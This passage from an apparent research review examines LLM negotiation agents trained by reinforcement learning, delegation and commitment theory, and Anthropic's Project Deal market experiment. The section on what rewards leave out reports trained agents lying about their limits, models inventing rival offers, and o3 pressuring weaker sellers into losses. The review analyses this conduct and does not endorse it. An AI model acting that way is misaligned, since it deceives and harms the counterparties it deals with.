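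At each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. Training then reinforced the attempts that earned more than the others for the same product. Over 60 steps, this came to about 30,000 negotiations.

### How the buyer learned

The untrained buyer tended to make a first offer close to its budget. Over the first 12 training steps, it learned to start much lower, which got it cheaper deals. It also almost stopped exceeding its budget, which it had done in about 10% of test negotiations before training.

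Between training steps 12 and 20, the buyer agent's opening offers were so low that sellers kept refusing, conversations ran long, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run. The average reward stopped rising because many conversations ended without a deal and earned zero, which offset the gains from a few very cheap deals.

From step 20 to step 30 of training, the buyer opened slightly higher and closed more deals again. Rewarding profit thus somewhat limits stubbornness, since a failed deal earns nothing. But the limit depends only on the profit the buyer loses when a deal fails, not on what the seller loses.

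In the last 30 steps, the opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute the high deal rate to better persuasion. That is plausible, but the buyer's prices changed along with its messages. Repeating the test without the messages would show how much they contributed.

In one example, the agents bargained over a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, met resistance and went straight to $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 0.79.

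### More profit from fewer deals

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer on 128 new products and compared it with others. The strongest of the other models was GPT-5.4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, set to reason at length. In the table, the begging, insulting and unyielding sellers are all Qwen3 with an added instruction about how to behave.

| Seller | Trained buyer: deals | Trained buyer: average reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: average reward |
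|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 92.0% | 0.766 | 91.8% | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.408 | 91.4% | 0.182 |
| Begging | 76.6% | 0.695 | 89.3% | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.499 | 63.7% | 0.227 |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.117 | 6.6% | 0.026 |

The trained buyer earned almost twice as much as a GPT-5.4 buyer, and closed just as many deals, when bargaining with the seller used in its training. It earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer when bargaining with a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never met, but it closed far fewer deals.

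Many of those failed negotiations could have ended in a worthwhile deal. Neither buyer ever exceeded its budget in these negotiations, and the seller couldn't go below its cost, so every completed deal hurt neither side. The GPT-5.4 buyer closed a deal in 91.4% of negotiations, so a deal must have been possible in at least that many. The trained buyer therefore missed at least 16 worthwhile deals in every 100 negotiations.

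Liu and colleagues appear to understate the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals with the GPT-5.4 seller. They define their "bargained ratio" as the buyer's share in completed deals. Their figures for the practice seller fit this definition, because a ratio of 0.84 multiplied by a deal rate of 92% gives roughly the average reward of 0.77. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, however, they give 0.408 for both the ratio and the average reward, although a quarter of the negotiations failed. The two figures can be equal only if the ratio here counts failed negotiations as zero. In that case, the trained buyer's share per completed deal was 0.408/0.75, or about 54%, compared with about 20% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

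Suppose 100 people each want a bicycle and each deal would create a surplus of $20. At these rates, GPT-5.4 buyers would close about 91 deals, gaining $364 for the buyers and $1,464 for the sellers. Trained buyers would close 75, gaining $816 for the buyers and $684 for the sellers. The buyers would be $452 better off and the sellers $780 worse off, a combined loss of $328. The real loss is probably smaller, because the deals that fail tend to be those with little surplus.

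Even the buyers benefit only if their limits reflect what they want. If going without a bicycle cost each of them more than about $28, and they forgot to include that in their limits, the GPT-5.4 buyer would serve them better on average.

With difficult sellers, training for profit didn't always lead to more refusals. When a seller begged for a higher price, the trained buyer conceded less than GPT-5.4 and closed fewer deals, but with an unyielding seller, it closed six times as many deals as GPT-5.4. The paper has two sets of results for the insulting and unyielding sellers, and the table uses the more detailed set. In the other set, the GPT-5.4 buyer's rewards are even lower, at 0.126 and −0.001 respectively.

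### When training made agents softer

Bergemann and colleagues, who ran the tournament won by o3, also trained bargaining agents, and their results look almost like the reverse. They used smaller Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated transcripts of another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

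| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile deals closed, 14B seller against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| The same, against o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| Share of surplus in completed deals, 8B buyer against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| The same, against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Sales at a loss when no deal was worthwhile, 8B seller against GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
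| The same, against o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms. It roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most cases, but they usually closed fewer deals. The 8B buyer was an exception, as its deal rate against GPT-4.1 also rose, from 53.5% to 69.8%. It had bargained very badly before, so it probably needed to learn the basics. Reinforcement learning then restored the models' deal rates, but they lost the better terms they had gained from imitation.

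Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward for pushing the agents towards agreement. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, and up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned zero surplus points. If the bicycle seller's limit is $60, an agent that sells for $55 gets the same surplus score as one that correctly refuses. A deal could therefore raise the surplus score but never lower it.

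This explanation of the sales at a loss is convincing. Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a full point for exceeding its budget, and after training it almost never did. But the 14B models rarely sold at a loss at any stage, so a weaker model may need the penalty more.

The reward explains the smaller share of the surplus less well, because Liu and colleagues also gave 0 for a failed deal and their buyer became tougher. The 14B seller may have ended up with a smaller share because closing more deals on worse terms was more profitable. After imitation, sellers' shares ranged from 51% to 68%, depending on the model, the opponent and the price of the item. Even at 68%, a seller that closes 49.3% of worthwhile deals gets only about 34% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, the 14B seller closed 99.0% of deals and got 40.2% of the surplus in those deals, or about 40% overall.

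The same arithmetic doesn't work for the 8B buyer. After imitation, it got about 28% of the available surplus against GPT-4.1 (40.8% of the surplus in 69.8% of deals). After reinforcement learning, it could not have got more than 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the buyer's surplus, which the reward was supposed to increase. One possible reason is that the other parts of the reward favoured quick agreement, since an agent that accepts early has fewer chances to issue an invalid command or accept an offer worse than one it has already refused.

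The opponents also differed. Liu and colleagues' buyer practised against an untrained mid-sized model that often conceded, while Bergemann and colleagues' models practised against GPT-4.1. As Green and Plunkett warned, whether a tactic is profitable may depend on the opponent. A developer therefore can't predict from the reward alone how tough an agent will become.

### One seller and several buyers

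Refusing an offer is less risky for a seller who has other buyers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller that bargained with three buyers at once. Each conversation was private, and the seller could send seven messages in total, with no more than three to any one buyer. It couldn't bargain to the end with every buyer, so it had to find out which ones were worth the effort.

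The three buyers came from the April study, so they had already learned to bargain hard. One had a budget of 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. All three had to open at 25–30% of the list price so that the seller couldn't tell them apart from their first offers.

The seller's reward was its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost. If a bicycle costs the seller $60 and has a list price of $100, selling it for $80 earns a reward of 0.5. The reward could not exceed 1, so the seller gained nothing by charging more than the list price. A failed sale earned 0, and offering or accepting a price below cost earned −1.

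Unlike the April buyer, this seller learned to close deals before it learned to push for better ones. In the first 12 of 72 steps, it stopped selling below cost, which it had done about a quarter of the time. Up to step 30, it closed more and more deals, but at prices barely above cost. After that, it began to insist on the list price, see which buyers raised their offers, and concentrate on the highest bidder. Its profit per deal rose from about 15% of the possible margin to 68%.

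On new products, the trained seller closed 82.8% of its negotiations and earned 0.580 on average. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, closed 68.0% and earned 0.123. The trained seller also made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the highest budget, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1. This benefits others besides the seller because the item usually goes to whoever values it most, so training for profit probably increased the total surplus in this market.

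The pattern changed when Liu and colleagues used five buyers with budgets spread evenly from 40% to 115% of the list price and let them choose their own opening offers. The trained seller still earned the most, at 0.540 against 0.400 for GPT-5.1. But it closed only 70.7% of its negotiations, because it had learned to wait for a rich buyer and this market didn't always have one. GPT-5.1 closed 95.1% without ever selling below cost. For the bicycle, the trained seller would average $21.60 in profit, compared with $16 for GPT-5.1, but would leave at least 24 more bicycles in every 100 unsold even though a buyer would have paid enough.

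### What the reward leaves out

None of these rewards accounts for the other side's gain, whether what the agent writes is true, or what happens after the deal. *Learning to Sell*, a September 2026 study of markets with several products, also scores a buyer on its share of the surplus.

The published transcripts contain plain falsehoods. In the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer offered $30 and wrote "I can go no higher", although its budget was $56. In the July study, the trained seller told a buyer "I cannot accept less than list price", which was $34.99. The seller's cost was $18.75, and it later sold to the same buyer for $32.50. The untrained buyer of the cologne truthfully called $56 its maximum, and paid it.

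The reward favored any falsehood that lowered the price and included no penalty for lying, but this doesn't establish that training taught these models to lie. The trained buyer also opened by offering $10 and saying it was tight on budget, but the instructions given to every buyer contained an example with the same excuse and price. The transcripts are only examples, and the measures that Liu and colleagues tracked during training don't include how often the agent said something false. Bluffing about one's limit is also a normal part of haggling, and some principals would want their agents to do it.

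Some models invent facts without any training for profit. When Shah and colleagues had models bargain over a house, o4-mini made up an outside option 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The main comparison had 100 negotiations per model, so these percentages represent only a handful of cases. Inventions were more common when the models had no information about the house and its neighbourhood. An invented rival offer is more serious than a bluff about one's limit, because the other side may give up more than it needs to in trying to beat an offer that doesn't exist.

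Pressure can do harm even when every statement is true. In the tournament, o3, which had no special training in bargaining, pushed weaker sellers into accepting losses. Bergemann and colleagues' own trained models almost never did this to GPT-4.1 or o3-mini. Liu and colleagues' studies can't show whether training for profit leads to this behavior, because their software prevented the practice opponents from accepting a loss. Their trained buyer might push an unprotected seller below cost, since its reward would not penalize it for doing so.

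The reward can also leave out things the principal wants, such as getting the right item. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which was better. A measure based only on the buyer's profit predicted their choices with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.80 when the measure also included how far the price had come down from the seller's first offer and how closely the item matched what the buyer wanted. Some improvement was expected, because Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit such judgements, but the match with the desired item got the largest weight.

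Finally, every training negotiation was a single encounter with a counterpart that would not remember it. A buyer who is told that a seller can't go below the list price, and then pays less, won't believe the claim next time. Someone selling one bicycle to a stranger can ignore this loss of trust, but it matters to a firm that buys from the same supplier every month.

Green and Plunkett's selling agent has the same problem on a larger scale. Refusing generous first offers works because buyers take a refusal as a sign that the price is firm. If most sellers used such an agent, buyers would learn that a generous opening gains them nothing. They would open lower, and the refusals would bring in fewer full-price sales.

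## When both sides delegate: commitment, patience and breakdown

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained for profit did best against sellers that gave way. If the seller also uses an agent that holds out, each agent may wait for a concession that the other will never make. This problem is older than software, since a lawyer or union official can also have instructions that leave no room to concede.

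### Why it can pay to be unable to concede

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit won't help much, because any buyer would say that. Schelling's solution was for the buyer to make the claim true by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Commitment means binding oneself in advance to a position so that the other side must adjust to it.

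A representative can have the same effect. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The buyer has no power to concede, so the seller gains nothing by pressing him. The bicycle seller, whose limit is $60, could similarly tell his agent to refuse anything below $75, then go hiking without a phone until after the buyer's Friday deadline. A buyer who values the bicycle at $80 and knows all this does best to pay $75.

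If the buyer doesn't know about the instruction, it only does harm. She offers $68, waits for the agent to lower its price, and leaves without the bicycle. She also has to believe the instruction, which is hard with LLM agents because some bluff about their limits and an owner can usually rewrite a prompt in seconds.

The digitally signed statement of instructions that Anthropic was considering in 2026 could make an agent's claims more believable, but it would also change the instructions principals write. A seller who signs his true limit of $60 invites an offer of $60.01, so he has a reason to sign $75 instead.

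Finally, the buyer must still be able to adjust. Schelling described two people who bargain by post and are each bound by a letter as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross, each may have committed to a price the other can no longer accept, and the sale fails. The same can happen when two principals instruct their agents on the same evening and then stop paying attention.

Any way out of a commitment weakens it. In the house example, the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller could offer them a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. An agent that can phone its owner has a similar weakness, because the other side will ask it to phone. The call may rescue a deal, but the owner can no longer use the agent's instructions to force a better price.

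Schelling also pointed out that an agent may have reasons of its own to be tough. A motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because backing down would hurt its reputation in later claims. Likewise, a retailer with 10,000 bicycles to sell can say that a discount for one buyer would mean a discount for all, while someone selling one bicycle can't.

### Sending a delegate in theory and in the laboratory

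Principals can also influence human agents through pay. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) analysed a game in which each principal signs a contract with an agent, everyone learns the terms of both contracts, and the agents then play. They showed that every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the game's only equilibrium in which everyone acts in their own interest at every stage. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

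Suppose the bicycle seller promises his agent $1 if the price is at least $70, and the buyer promises hers $1 if it is at most $70. Both agents can earn their dollar only at exactly $70, and since each knows the other's contract, neither has any reason to hold out. But contracts written around $62 or $78 would work just as well. Every price between $60 and $80 is Pareto optimal, so the theorem shows that public contracts can secure a deal, but it doesn't determine how the buyer and seller split the gains.

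An LLM agent earns no commission, so its prompt and training take the place of the contract, and the other side can normally see neither. Some economists have argued that a hidden contract can't serve as a commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) note in *Strategic Delegation* that Fershtman and Kalai had earlier found conditions under which unobserved delegation can still affect an ultimatum game.

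Fershtman and Gneezy tested this with people in ultimatum games where either the proposer or the responder could act through a delegate. They varied whether the proposer could observe the responder's arrangement. Responders gained from using a delegate when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives, as Schelling would have expected. When the proposer couldn't see the arrangement, Fershtman and Gneezy found that the responder's share fell, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A principal who keeps an agent's instructions secret may therefore do worse than by bargaining in person, if the other side assumes the agent will accept anything above its limit.

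Proposers also got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, since a proposer's take-it-or-leave-it offer is already final. Perhaps responders were less inclined to punish an unfair offer when it came through someone else.

Delegating isn't always an advantage. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals hired agents who competed for the work. Responders received significantly higher offers when principals had to use an agent than when principals made the offers themselves. The paper concludes that this result depends on the responder's power to reject and on the contract between principal and agent.

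### Two hard agents

In these experiments only one side at a time could gain from commitment. Suppose instead that the bicycle seller and the buyer each choose between a soft agent and a hard one. Two soft agents split the $20 surplus evenly and settle at $70. A hard agent insists on $15 of the surplus, so two hard agents never agree. A soft agent gives in to a hard one, so the price is $75 if only the seller's agent is hard and $65 if only the buyer's is.

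| | Buyer's agent is soft | Buyer's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is soft | seller gains $10, buyer gains $10 | seller gains $5, buyer gains $15 |
| Seller's agent is hard | seller gains $15, buyer gains $5 | no deal |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If the seller knows that the buyer's agent is soft, he should choose a hard one and gain $15 instead of $10. If he knows that the buyer's agent is hard, he should choose a soft one and gain $5 instead of nothing. So whoever visibly commits to a hard agent first gets $15.

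If neither can see what the other has chosen, each has to guess. Let q be the probability that the buyer's agent is hard. The seller's average gain is then

- 15 × (1 − q) with a hard agent;
- 10 × (1 − q) + 5 × q, or 10 − 5q, with a soft agent.

The seller expects to gain the same amount from a hard agent as from a soft one when q, the probability that the buyer's agent is hard, is 1/2. He does better with a hard agent if q is lower and with a soft one if q is higher. The same is true for the buyer. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither can predict the other's choice, each therefore sends a hard agent half the time. Both agents are hard in a quarter of bargains, and those bargains fail. Each principal expects to gain $7.50.

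Both principals would prefer to use soft agents every time and gain $10 each. But a principal who expects to meet a soft agent can gain another $5 by switching to a hard one, so a shared intention to use soft agents doesn't last unless something enforces it. At the equilibrium, a principal gains the same amount on average with either agent and ignores the fact that sending the hard one costs the other side $10 on average ($5 if the other agent is soft and $15 if it is hard).

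More demanding agents leave both principals worse off. If a hard agent insists on $18 and leaves a soft one $2, principals send hard agents 80% of the time, 64% of bargains fail, and each principal expects only $3.60. A higher cost of failure has the opposite effect. If hard agents again insist on $15, but a failed deal costs each side $5 for a wasted trip, principals send hard agents a third of the time and one bargain in nine fails. Each principal then expects $8.33, which is more than they would expect without the $5 loss.

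Most current agents close nearly every worthwhile deal between two parties, unlike the hard agents in this example. The example better describes agents whose principals forbid concessions or train them to hold out.

### What people do when both can commit

People given the power to commit use it less aggressively than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In another, both committed simultaneously. Commitments were binding in both versions.

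If only the responder can commit, a purely selfish one should demand €10 and leave the proposer with the €2 she would get anyway. Responders instead committed to demanding about half of the money or slightly more. When both sides could commit, both chose a roughly even split, although the proposer had nothing to gain by committing. In the late rounds of both versions, almost every pair reached a deal, while many pairs in an ordinary ultimatum game still failed to.

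This is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment knew there was €12 to divide. In the bicycle sale, each side knows only its own limit. A seller with a limit of $60 who thinks the buyer would pay $90 will consider $75 an even split. A buyer with a limit of $80 who thinks the seller would take $50 will consider $65 an even split. If both commit to the price they think is fair, they get no deal.

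Knowing about the other side's commitment doesn't always help. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which proposers conceded more to credible commitments, as Schelling argued. But responders who could learn of the proposer's commitment before making their own didn't adjust to it.

There is also some evidence that principals avoid aggressive delegates when aggression doesn't help them. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. They could reward profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which makes a manager compete harder. Theory predicted that owners would choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice was sensible, because an aggressive manager helps an owner only if the rival gives way, and managers facing a rival with a different contract didn't behave as predicted.

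### Patience as an instruction

Many agents concede over time instead of being hard or soft, and their patience then affects the price. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay multiplies each party's gain by that party's discount factor. Let d1 be the proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's, and suppose both parties know both.

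The proposer should offer the responder exactly what the responder could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If the proposer keeps a share x, and the responder would keep a share y when proposing in the next round, then

1 − x = d2 × y, and by the same reasoning 1 − y = d1 × x.

Solving these gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

With both factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If the bicycle seller makes the first proposal, he gains $10.53 and the price is $70.53. If his factor rises to 0.95 and the buyer's stays at 0.9, his share rises to 69% and the price to $73.79. The small increase in patience earns him over $3 more, even though the buyer accepts at once in both cases.

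A seller whose true discount factor is 0.9 could therefore gain by having his agent bargain as if it were 0.95, if the buyer's side believes it. If the buyer does the same, the seller's share falls back to 51%. In the model this contest is harmless, because the two sides still agree in the first round. If real agents take several rounds, the extra delay hurts both principals.

Liang and Xu tested how LLM agents respond to the discount factor in their prompts, which they call the agent's strategic patience. They distinguish it from the principal's economic patience, which is how much the principal actually loses by waiting. The two are the same when a person haggles face to face, but they can differ when software bargains because the principal can write any number in the prompt.

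In the main experiment, each agent's prompt included both discount factors. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the two factors differed most.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |

Reversing the two numbers moved about 31% of the surplus from one side to the other. All nine models responded to patience in the right direction, but they divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts.

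Liang and Xu call prompted patience the strongest single influence on the split because it accounts for 90% of the variation that their experimental conditions explain, but those conditions explain only about 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares. The rest comes from chance and from anything the conditions don't capture, including which company made the model. A firm with thousands of contracts would notice the effect of changing its agent's prompted patience, but knowing that setting does little to predict how any one negotiation will end.

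The best discount factor to write in an agent's instructions depends on which side it bargains for and which language model it uses. Liang and Xu tried factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one agent while keeping the other at 0.9, then valued the results at the principal's true factor. For sellers whose true factor was 0.9, writing 0.9 worked best on average with all nine models. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, exaggerating it to 0.9 worked best with seven of the nine, which fits Rubinstein's bargaining model.

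Buyers were less predictable. When their true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average with a lower number in the prompt. With GPT-5-mini, for example, writing 0.7 instead of 0.9 raised the buyer's average payoff by 234, in negotiations where the possible surplus was about $960 or $2,160. This is probably partly because impatient agents settle sooner. Negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds when both prompts had a factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. These gains are probably overestimates, since Liang and Xu picked the best of the three numbers after seeing the results.

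A principal who wants to copy this faces two problems. First, Liang and Xu didn't study what happens when both principals choose their agents' patience strategically. Second, both agents in the experiment always knew both patience numbers, but a real counterpart can't read the other side's prompt. It would have to infer patience from the agent's behaviour or rely on what the agent says, so an exaggerated number may have less effect than it did in the experiment.

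### Keeping a deadlock from destroying the deal

One remedy is to have the principals commit in turn, with the second able to see what the first has done. The second then gives way and no deal fails. But the first gets $15 and the second $5, so both will hurry to be first, and if they commit at the same moment, the deal can fail as before.

Another option is to penalize concessions instead of making them impossible. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, parties can retreat from a demand but face a penalty that depends on what they demanded. Dutta assumes that bargainers who are familiar with each other won't stick with a plan that both would rather renegotiate, and in the model they agree immediately. Other equilibria involve delay and gradual changes in demands. The buyer and seller of the bicycle might manage something similar by talking directly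 after their agents reach a deadlock, but this would make both agents' toughness less convincing.

Making a deadlock less costly can leave both principals worse off. Suppose that a mediator steps in whenever two hard agents fail to agree, sets the price at $70 and charges each side $7. A deadlock now leaves each principal with $3 instead of nothing. Hard agents are therefore less risky, and principals use them more often. In the new equilibrium, each side uses a hard agent five times in seven, and each principal expects $6.43, less than the $7.50 they expected without a mediator.

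Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. Principals change the game that their agents play, or the instructions for playing it, so that every principal does at least as well as before, however the agents would have played the original game. In the bicycle case, both principals agree to use the mediator but tell their agents to bargain as if a deadlock were still worth nothing. The agents then bargain hard as often as they would have without the mediator. If that is half the time, a quarter of the bargains go to the mediator, and each principal expects $7.50 plus a quarter of $3, or $8.25.

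The improvement is safe because the principals don't need to know how often their agents bargain hard. If the agents never deadlock, the agreement changes nothing, and if they always do, each principal gains $3 every time.

A change can be better on average without being safe. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares a game of Chicken with a trivial game that pays each player $5, and notes that the better choice depends on how the players would resolve Chicken. Similarly, a rule that the bicycle must sell for $70 would give each principal $10, well above $7.50, but a seller whose agent would have got $75 would lose $5. A seller who is confident that his hard agent will meet a soft one will reject the fixed price, but he can still accept the mediator.

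The argument assumes that the agents bargain as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states this as the assumption that players will reach corresponding outcomes in two games if the games have the same structure and neither contains an action that is always worse than another. This is reasonable for an agent that calculates its moves from a table of payoffs, because a deadlock is still worth zero in the table. But an LLM that has learned about the mediator may bargain differently despite its instructions, so a developer would have to test for that.

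*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the agents, in games where each principal submits a program. The programs first determine what the principals' usual agents would have done. A deal at, say, $75 would stand. If the usual agents would have deadlocked and both programs contain the same "renegotiation" procedure, the programs replace the deadlock with something better for both principals, such as a sale at $70. The principals don't need a mediator and lose nothing to fees.

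Neither side can easily check that the other has kept to the arrangement. Suppose the buyer's agent is still hard half the time, but the seller secretly makes his agent hard every time because the mediator has made deadlocks cheaper. His expected gain rises from $8.25 to $9, while the buyer's falls from $8.25 to $4. In a single sale, she sees only that his agent was hard, as an honest seller's agent would be half the time. A marketplace that handled many of his sales could notice that half of them ended in deadlock instead of a quarter.

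*Promises Made, Promises Kept* deals with commitments that others can check after the event. It is easy to check whether the bicycle sold for $70 after a deadlock, but hard to tell whether the seller wrote a tougher prompt because he knew about the mediator, even for someone who can read the prompt.

The principals must also choose among possible rules for settling a deadlock, since a sale at $65, $70 or $75 is better for both sides than no sale. The seller would like the rule to set the price at $75, and the buyer would like it set at $65. If each insists, they are playing the original game again, this time over the rule. A marketplace could avoid this by setting one rule for everybody before anyone lists a bicycle.

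Even then, private limits remain a problem. A buyer who would pay at most $66 would rather have no deal than pay a fallback price of $70, so the rule must let her decline. Asking both sides for their limits would bring back the incentive to misstate them.

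## Unequal agents and who bears the loss

If two agents bargain equally hard, both of the people they represent may lose the deal. When one agent is better than the other, the deal usually goes through, but the person with the weaker agent gets less from it.

Bargaining through unequal agents can be unfair in three ways. If the bicycle seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $80, a price of $78 gives the seller $18 of the $20 surplus, so the split is lopsided. Another buyer with the same limit may get no bicycle because her agent quit too soon. And the buyers may never learn that a better agent would have helped, because each sees only her own negotiation. An agent can avoid one of these problems and still cause another. If it accepts the first tolerable offer, the person it represents rarely goes without a deal but regularly gives up most of the surplus.

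### Two grades of agent in one market

Anthropic's Project Deal is the best evidence so far on all three, because people traded their own belongings and were assigned agents at random. In December 2025, 69 employees in the San Francisco office each had a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene.

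Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about the two models or which market was the real one. In the real market, which was one of the all-Opus ones, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

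| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

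The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the average price, whether they were buying or selling. Some gaps were much larger. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus, which asked for $60 and let several buyers bid it up, and for $35 through Haiku, which asked for $40 and came down. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Even Opus bargained carelessly at times. In the $65 bicycle sale, the buyer's agent, also Opus, had announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100.

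The price differences only moved money from one colleague to another. Missed deals could be worse, since nobody gains from a trade that doesn't happen, but other people may have made those trades instead. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 of them in the real market, so the other three averaged 199. The weaker agents therefore don't seem to have reduced the number of deals, unless the second all-Opus market was unusually busy. People with Opus agents probably made most of the deals that people with Haiku agents missed.

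Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. That split is consistent with people having no preference, and also with 60% of people preferring Opus. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also produce an average fairness rating of 4. And more deals are only better if the person wants the goods, whereas one participant's Opus agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

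Still, the participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. Someone who buys one bicycle through one agent has nothing to compare the price with, so they are even less likely to notice a loss of a few dollars.

Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the advantage was about $1, which could easily be chance. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave their agents the same instruction did not pay less.

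The sequel, Project Swap, had a similar result. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an October 2026 article on the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to make sure everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions did change behaviour. But on a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents did only 0.02 points better than cooperative ones, while Opus did 0.12 better than Haiku.

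These results come from volunteers at a single AI company, who mostly traded cheap things in a market that Anthropic had not designed to be adversarial. Some cared more about their colleagues than about the money, and one asked his agent not to make him look like a haggler. The price comparisons include only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better. A company trying to make money from strangers might exploit a weak agent much more, so the size of the gap could be quite different outside the office.

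### Strong agents against weak ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of agents over larger sums, though the agents did not bargain for real people. Nine models, each acting as both buyer and seller, negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

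Zhu and colleagues measured the loss from using a weak agent by comparing 39 cases in which every pairing of agents reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models were the weak ones.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price | A $1,000 phone at that discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | $939 |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0–5.1% | $949–970 |
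| Strong | Weak | 11.3–17.4% | $827–887 |

Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers did, probably because strong sellers conceded little to any buyer. A buyer who could have got at most 6% off can lose only that 6%, while a weak seller can end up selling at cost.

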